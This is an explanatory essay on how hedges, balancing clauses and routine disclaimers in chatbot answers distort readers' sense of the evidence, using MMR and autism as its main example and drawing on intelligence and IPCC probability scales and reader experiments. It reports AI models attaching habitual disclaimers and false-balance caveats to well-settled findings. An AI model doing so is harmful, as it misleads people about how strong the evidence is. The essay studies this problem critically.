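# Caveats and Hedges That Misrepresent the Weight of Evidence in AI Answers

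## What a caveat should tell a reader

A caveat is any wording that limits or questions a claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, often use caveats such as "may", "some experts disagree" and "consult a professional". Readers who cannot check the research rely on these phrases to judge how strong it is. An answer can badly mislead them even when every sentence in it is true, either by raising too many doubts about a well-tested finding or by leaving out the doubts about a weak one.

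Researchers have tested many times whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, and found that it does not. Suppose three people ask a chatbot whether it does and get these replies.

- A plain answer: "No. Studies of more than a million children have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism."
- The same answer with a routine disclaimer: "No. Studies of more than a million children have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. This is general information, not medical advice. Every child is different, so please talk to your paediatrician about any concerns."
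- The same answer with a balancing clause: "No. Studies of more than a million children have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. However, a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* proposed a link, some parents remain worried, and the later studies are observational, so they cannot exclude an effect in a very small group of children."

Every sentence here is true, and a lot of evidence supports the part that all three share. Geddes (2025), in *Can MMR vaccines cause autism?*, lists two large cohort studies (studies that follow a group of people over time), one from 2002 with more than 500,000 Danish children and one from 2019 with more than 650,000. Neither found a link. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, combined two studies with 1,194,764 children in a 2021 review, summarised in Cochrane's *Does the measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (MMRV) vaccine protect children*.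 Judging by their size, these are probably the same two cohorts, so the review should not count as a third study. The vaccinated children had 0.93 times the autism rate of the unvaccinated. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.85 to 1.01, so it does not rule out an increase of about 1%. Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, reported on research that also found no higher risk from vaccination before the age of two.

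Seeing a paediatrician is sensible advice, but a model could attach it to any question about a child's health, so it carries no information about this one. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) uses the European Food Safety Authority's definition of uncertainty as limitations in knowledge that affect "the range and probability of possible answers". "Every child is different" does not affect the answer to whether MMR causes autism. The guidance lists an unqualified conclusion among eight ways of expressing what an assessment found, so a plain "no" is a good way to report uncertainty when the assessment supports it.

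The balancing clause is worse, because it looks like evidence. The *Lancet* paper described 12 children, eight of them with autism. *Vaccine Safety*, a review of vaccine myths, points out that the paper contained no true comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and that the journal later retracted it over misrepresented data. The paper's only support for a link was a coincidence of timing, and symptoms of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get the vaccine anyway. A reader who learns only that a paper "proposed a link" may well assume that its evidence is as strong as that of the Danish studies.

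The remark about observational studies is fairer, because such studies do have weak points. As Dolan explains, a family's healthcare habits and early worries about a child's development can influence both when the child gets the vaccine and whether the child gets a diagnosis. But the remark leaves out how little this limitation changes the conclusion.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

"It's uncertain" can mean at least four things, and a caveat is of little use until the reader knows which.

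A caveat may mean that the claim is not very probable or that the evidence for it is poor, and one can be true without the other. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues call doubt about the claim direct uncertainty and doubt about the underlying evidence indirect uncertainty. In their example of a criminal trial, a DNA match might favour guilt over innocence by a factor of ten million, which is a direct statement about the case. The court should trust that figure less if the DNA database was poor or someone contaminated the sample, and doubts of this kind are indirect uncertainty.

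For the quality of evidence, medicine has a published scale. The GRADE Working Group, an international group of specialists in research methods, sorts the evidence for an estimated effect into four levels of certainty:

- High: the assessors are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
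- Low: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is probably substantially different.

Under the usual rules, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Assessors then lower the level for faults such as inconsistent results, or raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Because study design counts for so much, a small body of evidence can get a higher grade than a much larger one. Cochrane graded the evidence for the chickenpox vaccine as high based on one randomised trial with 2,279 children, but graded the evidence on MMR and autism, which covered over 500 times as many children, as moderate. In the same summary, the reviewers still wrote without qualification that the vaccines "did not cause autism". This is consistent with the grade, because "moderate" is a technical rating for a body of studies. A model that turns it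 into "the evidence is only moderate, so a link remains possible" is wrongly giving the word its everyday meaning.

The grade also doesn't show whether the evidence answers the question. Cochrane gave the evidence on MMR and inflammatory bowel disease a moderate grade too, but the reviewers called it insufficient to decide. The odds ratio, a comparison similar to the rate ratio above, was 1.42, with an interval from 0.93 to 2.16, which ranges from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. A caveat that gives only the grade would make this question look as settled as the earlier one, which does have an answer.

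Institutions have had trouble with this too. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in the same category as cigarettes, "Carcinogenic to humans", considerable public confusion followed. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the agency judges the evidence of a link to be equally convincing for both, and the category doesn't indicate how large either risk is.

A third thing a caveat can report is how far experts agree. They agree closely that the evidence does not show vaccines cause autism. WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) records that the organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed the question several times between 2002 and 2012 and each time found that the evidence did not support a causal link. The committee reached the same view in late 2025 after reviewing 31 newer studies, according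 to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. Agreement is different from probability. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some intelligence officers put the chance that he was there at 30 or 40%, and others at 80 or 90%. Barack Obama, in an account that van der Bles and colleagues quote, summed this up as "basically 50–50". Someone who heard only that summary would not have known that hardly anyone in the room seems to have put the chance near 50%. Agreement is also different from the quality of the evidence, since experts can all agree that the studies on a question are bad.

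Last, a caveat can indicate how sure the model is of its own answer. A model may be unsure of the dose of a rarely used drug even though any pharmacist could look it up. "I'm not certain about this" is then honest and useful, as long as the reader understands that the doubt is about the model's answer. In an answer about the MMR vaccine, many readers could reasonably take the same sentence to mean that the science is uncertain. For the drug dose, the model can avoid this ambiguity by saying "I may have the figure wrong; the manufacturer's leaflet will have it."

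### Weight of evidence and distortion

The weight of evidence is how strongly all the available evidence supports a claim, given its amount, quality and consistency. It is broader than a GRADE level. Cochrane's grade for autism covers two studies from a search that ended in May 2019, while the weight of evidence also includes later studies and any other relevant evidence.

Weight is not something that anyone can read off an instrument, so in practice people have to estimate it. Three further terms make the estimate usable:

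- Warranted strength is the strength of support that competent assessors of the evidence give a claim.
- Inferred strength is the strength of support that a reader believes the claim has after reading an answer.
- Distortion is inferred strength minus warranted strength.

In an invented example, assessors rate the evidence for the claim "MMR does not cause autism" at 97 on a scale from 0 (no support) to 100 (as strong as evidence gets). A reader of the plain answer rates it at 95, and a reader of the answer with the balancing clause rates it at 70. The distortions are −2 and −27, negative because the answers made the evidence look weaker than it is. In a second invented example, the claim is that a supplement improves sleep, and the evidence is one small trial. Assessors rate it at 30, and a reader whose chatbot left out the size of the trial rates it at 65. That distortion is +35, positive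 because the answer made the evidence look stronger than it is.

The sign of the distortion depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim is "MMR causes autism", the same balancing clause gives a positive distortion, because it suggests support for a claim that has almost none. Anyone measuring distortion therefore has to fix the wording of the claim first. Distortion also varies between readers. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who accepted climate change and people who doubted it drew different conclusions from the same range of predicted temperatures, each group leaning towards what it already believed. Distortion is therefore best treated as an average over readers, and measuring it takes a proper scoring protocol. Where competent assessors disagree, warranted strength is a range, and a reader whose belief falls anywhere inside it has not been misled.

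Caveats come in several kinds, and they bend inferred strength by different routes. All the examples below concern MMR.

| Kind of caveat | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | A word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim | "The vaccine *probably* does not cause autism." |
| Routine disclaimer | A caveat attached by habit, whatever the evidence | "Consult a professional before making any decision." |
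| Balancing clause | A clause that sets an opposing view beside a claim | "However, some parents believe that the vaccine harmed their child." |
| Ungrounded qualification | A caveat with no support in the material the writer was given | "The follow-up may have been too short", in a summary of a text that does not mention follow-up |

An answer should hedge a claim that is likely but not certain, and include a balancing clause when the evidence is split. It creates false balance when it presents views as comparably supported even though the evidence clearly favours one.

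People write misleading caveats too. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page *Autism and Vaccines*. In the version online in April 2026, the first key point was that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that the vaccines given to infants are linked to autism. Much further down, the page acknowledged that official reviews had found no association for the MMR vaccine, with a "high strength of evidence".

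The opening caveat makes the question look open in two ways. It sets a standard that no observational study can meet, since some effect will always be too small or too rare to exclude. By that standard, no safety question could ever be settled. It also extends doubt about other vaccines to MMR. The official reviews that the page quoted as inconclusive dealt with other vaccines, mainly the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but the caveat was at the top of the page and so applied to MMR too. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* says the result falsely suggests that the question is still open. The agency had altered the page by July 2026, but Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, reported that it still called the claim not evidence-based. A chatbot that searches the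 web may well find this page and repeat its caveats.

### Why calibration is a different property

Much of the research on uncertainty in language models concerns calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out correct. If a model is calibrated, then of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level:

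P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

This is useful, but it differs from reporting evidence faithfully. For example, a model can be 99% sure, and correct, that Cochrane found the evidence on MMR and inflammatory bowel disease insufficient, while support for any conclusion about the disease remains low. If the model writes firmly that the vaccine does or does not cause bowel disease because of that 99%, it has confused the fourth kind of uncertainty with the first.

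A model can also score well on calibration and still write a misleading caveat. Researchers usually test calibration on quiz questions with an answer key. A model might mark "MMR causes autism" as false with 98% confidence and get full credit, then, when a parent asks, add a clause that makes the evidence sound balanced. The clause would not change the calibration score, which is calculated only from the confidence figure and the answer key.

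A model can even be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If 50 of 100 claims are true and the model answers "50% likely" to every one, it is perfectly calibrated on that set, but it has made every settled question look like a toss-up. Calibration is also measured over many answers, so a well-calibrated model can still distort the evidence in its answer to one parent.

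Preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Raters cannot read millions of answers, so developers train a reward model on the raters' choices and use it to score answers during preference training. If raters like answers that sound cautious, or ones that sound confident, the reward model can learn to favour that tone regardless of the evidence. A model judge is a language model that researchers use in place of a human annotator to label or score text, for instance to count the hedges in thousands of answers. Researchers can trust its labels only to the extent that they match those of careful human readers.

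## How readers turn probability words into numbers

A hedge such as "probably" works only if the reader gives it roughly the strength the writer meant. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent described an early failure in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 his office issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was shaken, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

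Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had approved the sentence without noticing that they interpreted its forecast differently. This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether the earlier ones had the same problem.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to tie words to numbers. They first took 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but the evidence in intelligence work was too poor to support such fine distinctions, and readers would not have picked them up from the words. They then set five levels of probability and found a phrase for each. Kent kept "possible" off the scale and reserved it for important events that are neither certain nor impossible and that nobody can put odds on. He wanted writers to stop attaching adjectives to it, as in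 "serious possibility".

The office never adopted the scale as a fixed vocabulary. Kent called his opponents "poets" but admitted they had one good argument: readers use words loosely too, so a writer who picks a word for its exact odds may get nothing across. He wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by David Wark that appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, and much disagreement about the rest.

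### Two official scales

Kent's idea eventually became a rule. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, is a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and it requires analysts to choose from fixed sets of seven terms. The director of national intelligence last reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, prints its own seven terms in its reports.

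| Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: over 99% |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: over 66% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
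| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |

The two modern scales differ: an 85% chance is "very likely" on the one American intelligence analysts use but only "likely" on the one used in climate reports. A language model's training data probably include many documents of both kinds, and most of its users have never seen either scale.

Both bodies distinguish likelihood from confidence, much as van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect uncertainty. A likelihood alone doesn't show how easily new evidence could change it. For example, "even chance" fits both a fair coin and a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet.

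In the IPCC's fourth assessment, confidence referred to whether the underlying data, models and analyses were correct, and likelihood to whether a specific outcome would occur (IPCC, 2018). One working group mostly used likelihood and another mixed the two, so the panel met in 2010 to agree on a common approach. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the framework had not changed in the ten years since, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

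ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior officials who could not make sense of sentences that contained both. It doesn't seem to have helped much. A 2019 paper from NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, says that agencies still disagreed about what a confidence level measures. It also says the two ratings can't be fully independent. "They will probably invade tomorrow, and we have moderate confidence in this" makes sense, but "they will almost certainly invade tomorrow, and we have low confidence in this" does not, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty. The paper adds that analysts appeared to rate most of their reports "moderate" by default. A rating used that often, like a routine disclaimer, does little to help readers tell well-supported judgments from weak ones.

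### What readers take the words to mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether a published scale changes what readers understand. They showed 223 people from a university community 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, people gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors meant, and the lowest and highest values those authors might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could click to open the IPCC's table of probability terms. The other two groups saw a range of numbers beside each term, one the official range and the other a narrower range within it.

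Without numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, a little below the official minimum of 90%. The spread was the bigger problem, with a quarter of the participants taking "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so by this measure adding "very" had no effect. The clickable table made little difference. Only 6% of the people who had it gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official one, compared with 3% of those who had no table. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better. It moved the medians to 90% for "very likely" and 17% for "very unlikely", and cut the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

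The figures for the negative terms may exaggerate the confusion. Several sentences contained double negatives, which some readers may have misread. One called it very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". The researchers had created some of these double negatives by swapping the original term for its opposite.

The drift towards the middle also appears beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a survey with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

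The official definitions of probability words may be partly at fault. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from the numbers that people attach to the words, an idea also used in some proposals for rewriting a model's hedges. According to Budescu, a scale drawn from American answters matched about 40% of the readings that Australian and British participants gave, which is still a minority but more than the 26% that the IPCC's own scale matched.

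In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with ICD 203, whose ranges, unlike the IPCC's, do not overlap. They recruited 924 volunteers, about half of them from Australia, and gave everyone the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. They scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the score is 10/19, or 53%.

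| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Term alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the term | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link or a mouse-over range ever used it. Among those who did, the overlap was only 44% and 49%, perhaps because most of them didn't use it for every sentence. A glossary behind a link in a chatbot's interface would probably do no better. The brackets were a clear improvement, but readers still gave a best estimate outside the printed range nearly a fifth of the time.

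In this experiment, readers' estimates drifted towards 50% for the extreme terms but not for "likely", which averaged 73%, somewhat above the centre of the official range. In an earlier study of IPCC sentences, the average for "likely" was 54%. The studies differed in subject matter and format. The IPCC prints "likely" as "> 66%", without an upper limit, and Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers drifted less towards the middle when they saw both limits. A model that adds numbers to its hedges should therefore write "66–100%" rather than "more than 66%".

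A model that gives a probability word without a number can follow the official scales and still mislead the reader. Suppose assessors put a claim at 93 out of 100 and the model calls it "very likely", as both scales prescribe. If a reader takes that to mean 65%, and we treat the reader's probability as the inferred strength, the distortion is 65 − 93 = −28.

The usual objection to numbers is that they look more scientific than they are. A Canadian intelligence unit faced this objection when it added figures such as "1/10" to its verbal forecasts between 2004 and 2011. Wintle and colleagues cite a report that the analysts resisted the numbers at first but got used to them, and that the practice drew more attention to their judgments. The objection is stronger for a chatbot, which can produce a figure for anything, so a range is only worth including if there is some basis for it.

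### Words that point up or down

Converting a probability word into a number loses some of its meaning. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research on what psychologists call directionality. "There is some chance that it will work" and "it is quite uncertain that it will work" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. One test is to ask people to complete a sentence with a reason. For example, they might say that a tennis player has "a chance" of winning because she is strong and skilful, but that it is "uncertain" she will win because her opponent is good.

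The effect on decisions can be large. In an experiment that Teigen describes, people read about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those told this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. In a third group, given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

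So two readers can report the same probability and still take opposite advice from what they read. A measure of distortion based only on the reported number would miss this. A model's hedge can also mislead even when its strength is right. "It is not completely certain that the MMR vaccine is unrelated to autism" is compatible with a 99% probability that there is no link, but it encourages readers to think of reasons for one.

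Kent also noticed this problem, and his solution was to use a few more words. In a footnote, he observed that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the scale and calls it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than intended.

Hearing a negative phrase twice can also make an event seem less likely than hearing it once. Teigen cites studies in which people heard from two advisers. When both called a rise in share prices "rather likely", listeners were more confident of a rise than after hearing only one. When both said a rise was "not completely certain", listeners thought it less likely than after hearing only one. A chatbot answer that repeats the same mild doubt in three places may have a similar effect, although these studies used separate speakers.

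The choice between a positive and a negative phrase can also convey information. People who have just raised a probability from 30% to 60% tend to call the event "probable", while those who have lowered it from 90% to 60% tend to call it "not certain". A reader used to this pattern may take a negative phrase as a sign that the evidence has recently weakened, which is a mistake if the model used the phrase out of habit.

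### Severity and politeness

The meaning of a probability word also depends on how bad the outcome is. One health authority proposed calling a medical risk "high" if it exceeds 1%, and "low" only if it is below 0.01%. But Teigen reports that students and even doctors take a "high risk" to be around 40–50% and a "low risk" to be around 5–10%. If a model used the proposed scale and called a 2% risk "high", a patient could think the danger is twenty times what it is. Even with the exact figure in front of them, people judged a complication that affects 2 in 1,000 patients to be worse when the text called it a high risk than when it called it a low one.

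A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say "possibly" out of politeness, and save "probably" for cases that are almost certain. Patients often recognise this as tact and raise the probability, but those who take the word literally come away with too low a figure. People who want to alert the public may instead choose strong words for a severe but unlikely danger, and an audience that expects this will discount the words. Budescu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that the meaning of probability words changed with the severity of the event. Those researchers suspected that the public might therefore underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports, because the panel's words mean the same thing however bad the outcome is.

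It's hard to know which adjustment people make when they read a chatbot's answer. If someone asks about a lump and gets the word "possibly", the word may reflect a low probability, or it may reflect the tactful phrasing of the many doctors quoted in the model's training data.

### The qualifiers missing from the Iraq estimate

Sometimes readers never see a qualifier. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a white paper for the public. The classified version opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public version omitted "We judge that", so the claim read as a fact. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in its 2004 report on the prewar intelligence and concluded that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

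Kent's essay noted that "we judge" was coming into use in estimates. He hoped people would read it as equivalent to "probably", which is about 75% on his scale. On that reading, the edit changed a probable judgment into a certain one.

But nobody had agreed on that reading by 2002. NIU lists the Iraq estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it, so even officials with access to the classified text couldn't have said how much doubt "we judge" expressed. The Senate committee also found that most of the major judgments in the classified version either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Cutting qualifiers from the public version made the overstatement worse, but restoring them would not have corrected the classified judgments. A model that summarises a report can also drop qualifiers, or it can preserve the wording of a report that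 was overconfident to begin with.

### How language models read and use the same words

If a model attached very different numbers to these words than people do, its hedges would mislead even a careful reader. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale from 0 to 100, ten times each. It compared the averages with a human benchmark that combines 20 older studies.

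The models put the words in the same order as people, and nearly all of them gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" the obvious values. They gave most other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree about this word more than about most others, some placing it near zero and some near 50, so the human average describes few readers. Kent's advice to keep "possible" off the scale still looks sound.

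The gap may be slightly wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely". The paper's abstract presents this as a systematic bias, but the body of the paper describes it as only "suggestive". The difference averaged about 2 percentage points and disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers. Models also treated "likely" and "unlikely" more symmetrically than people did. If the two words were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. The average estimates add up to 85% for people and almost 96% for models.

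Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. Someone who switches between chatbots may therefore see the same word used with different meanings. Petridis and colleagues also gave the models a number, asked for a word that fits it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stands for. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the latest, and the models that deviated most from people were small open ones.

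All this concerns how a model interprets a word by itself. What the word indicates when the model uses it in an answer is another matter, and Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested it. They compiled a table of 115 expressions with the average number that people give to each, then told models to include such expressions in their answers to maths, science and medical questions. An answer's uncertainty score was the average over its *N* expressions:

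uncertainty = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − *c*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the value people give the *i*-th expression, on a scale from 0 to 1. If models use the words as people do, wrong answers should get higher scores than right ones.

They did so more often than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set in the main comparison. That comparison mostly used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are both now old. In the eighth combination, GPT-4o on school-level maths problems, the scores were worse than chance, so a reader who trusted the more confident answers would have done worse than one who ignored the wording.

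The researchers then replaced the human values with ones learned from the models' results. Their method chooses the *c* for each expression that best predicts whether the answers are right. In the simplest case, each answer contains one expression, and the best value is the share of answers with that expression that are correct. If a model is right in 70% of the answers where it writes "possible", the word should mean 70% when that model uses it. The full method also pulls the values of similar expressions towards each other, because some are too rare to estimate alone. The learned values differed substantially from the human ones. For instance, "possible" often went with much less uncertainty than people would assume. Petridis and colleagues found a gap in the same direction.

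A table like this would help a reader decide how far to trust a model's answer to an exam question. Like a calibration score, it wouldn't show whether "likely" is the right word for the evidence on a drug or a vaccine. Someone has to check that separately, and a model judge may not do it reliably. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same expression a higher probability when they treat the statement it qualifies as true. People do this too, but much less. A judge with this bias could score two identical hedges differently depending on which claim it treats as true.

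## What readers infer from routine disclaimers

Readers can look up or guess the rough probability that a word like "likely" conveys. "Consult a professional" conveys no probability, but readers can still learn something from it by asking why the writer added it. A warning deserves attention when it comes from a doctor who seldom gives one, but not when it comes from someone who ends every conversation with it.

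How far a caveat should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often the writer adds it when the evidence is weak than when it is strong. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(caveat given weak evidence) / P(caveat given strong evidence)

A routine caveat may appear more often when the evidence is weak than when it is strong. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives a ratio, and a reader who sees the caveat should multiply the odds that the evidence is weak by that ratio. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief. If the caveat is equally common in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the caveat gives the reader no information about the strength of the evidence.

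In an invented example, half of the claims people ask about have strong evidence behind them and half have weak evidence. A careful expert adds a caveat to 80% of the weak claims and 20% of the strong ones. The expert's caveat is four times as likely on a weak claim as on a strong one, so it lowers the chance that the evidence is strong from 50% to 20%. A chatbot adds a caveat to 95% of the weak claims and 90% of the strong ones. Its caveat is only about 1.06 times as likely on a weak claim, so the chance of strong evidence falls only to about 49%.

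| Writer | Caveats on weak claims | Caveats on strong claims | Chance of strong evidence after a caveat | Chance of strong evidence without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Chatbot | 95% | 90% | 49% | 67% |

A reader who takes the chatbot for such an expert will put the chance of strong evidence at 20% when an answer has a caveat, which is 29 points below the correct figure of 49%. When an answer has no caveat, the reader will put the chance at 80%, which is 13 points too high. The correct figure is 67% because the chatbot leaves the caveat off 10% of the strong claims and 5% of the weak ones.

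These errors don't cancel out, since only 7.5% of the chatbot's answers come without a caveat. If strong evidence counts as 100 and weak evidence as 0, this reader rates the evidence about 25 points too low on average. The reader also loses most of the ability to tell strong claims from weak ones. Someone who reads the expert's answers gives strong claims an average of 68 and weak claims 32, while someone who reads the chatbot's answers gives them 26 and 23.

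The ratio matters more than how common the caveat is. A writer who adds one to 8% of weak claims and 2% of strong ones also has a ratio of 4, so each caveat is as informative as the expert's. But when this writer omits the caveat, the chance that the evidence is strong rises only from 50% to 52%.

Regular users may learn to ignore a chatbot's disclaimers, which would correct the 29-point error. But they would then probably also skip the rare caveat that matters, if it looks like the others.

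Psychologists have found several ways in which real readers depart from this arithmetic. Their experiments used adverts, references and news headlines rather than AI answers, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens with a chatbot.

### Weak support that lowers belief

An answer can make a claim look doubtful without any caveat by giving a weak reason for it. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman described this "weak evidence effect" in 2011. In one question, they asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 (Brown University, 2011). People who first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than people who hadn't, although others who saw the statement about the credit by itself rated it as evidence in favour.

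The effect also appeared when people had money at stake. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment with 98 people, run about a month before the 2010 US midterm elections. They could take $10 for certain, or $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. Those who had just read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado were less likely to bet on a Republican win than those who had not.

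Fernbach and his colleagues think people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget about the others. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* describes the calculation that people ought to make. If the cause they have read about would produce the outcome with probability *w*, and all other causes together would produce it with probability *a*, then:

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)

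Suppose the endorsement had a 5% chance of winning the House for the party, and everything else had a 60% chance. If the two are independent, the party's chance of winning is 1 − 0.95 × 0.40, or 62%, slightly more than without the endorsement. Someone who thinks only about the endorsement will give an estimate well below 60%.

A second explanation is that people usually give their best argument, so a weak one suggests that they have nothing better. According to the abstract of Fernbach's paper, reprinted in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, one of the five experiments ruled this explanation out. But *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) found good support for it in a game called the Stick Contest.

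In the game, two contestants can see five sticks, each one to nine inches long, but a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then acted as the judge.

Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. At face value, this is weak evidence for "longer". But if it is the contestant's longest stick, the other four are no longer than six inches, and the average may well be below five. About two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence, they rated the contestant's case 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the evidence backfired. The remaining third, who didn't expect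 this, gave an average rating of 50.1.

Both explanations may be right, in different settings. The judges in the Stick Contest knew that each contestant wanted to win, whereas a sentence about a tax credit has no obvious advocate. How readers interpret a chatbot's answer would then depend largely on whether they expect it to give its best evidence first. If they do, "some studies have found no link between MMR and autism" could leave them with more doubt than a plain "no".

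### Faint praise

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, expressed the signal explanation in Bayesian form, and developed it further in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013). Their example is a reference for James, who wants to study mathematics at university. His maths teacher writes only that he is punctual and polite. Let *h* stand for "James is good at maths" and *n* for "the teacher does not mention his maths". Then:

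P(not *h* given *n*) = P(not *h*) × P(*n* given not *h*) / P(*n*)

The reference harms James if the teacher is more likely to leave out maths when James is bad at it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher would leave it out 10% of the time if James were good at maths and 80% of the time if he weren't. A reader who starts at even odds should then put the chance that James is good at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80), or 11%. A tutor who hardly knows James might leave it out 70% of the time if he were good and 80% if he weren't. The chance would then be 47%, so the same polite sentence would hurt James much less if it came from the tutor.

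The 2009 paper tested this with 95 students at Cardiff University. They read James's application, rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, and rated him again after reading the reference. When the maths teacher wrote only that James was punctual and "always did his best to look smart", the ratings fell. When the teacher first praised his mathematical ability at length, the same remark raised them. The remark had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw James once a term.

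The researchers also asked the students how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if he had it and if he didn't. Predictions based on these answers correlated moderately with the actual ratings (0.43). In a more direct test, the effect disappeared among students whose answers didn't predict it, but there were only four of them. The statistical evidence for a difference between teacher and tutor was also fairly weak.

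A reader who assumes that a chatbot has read all the research is like someone reading the teacher's reference. If the chatbot's only support for a well-tested vaccine is that health agencies recommend it, this reader may conclude that there are no good studies. The Cardiff results suggest putting the strongest evidence first. A minor supporting point should then do no harm.

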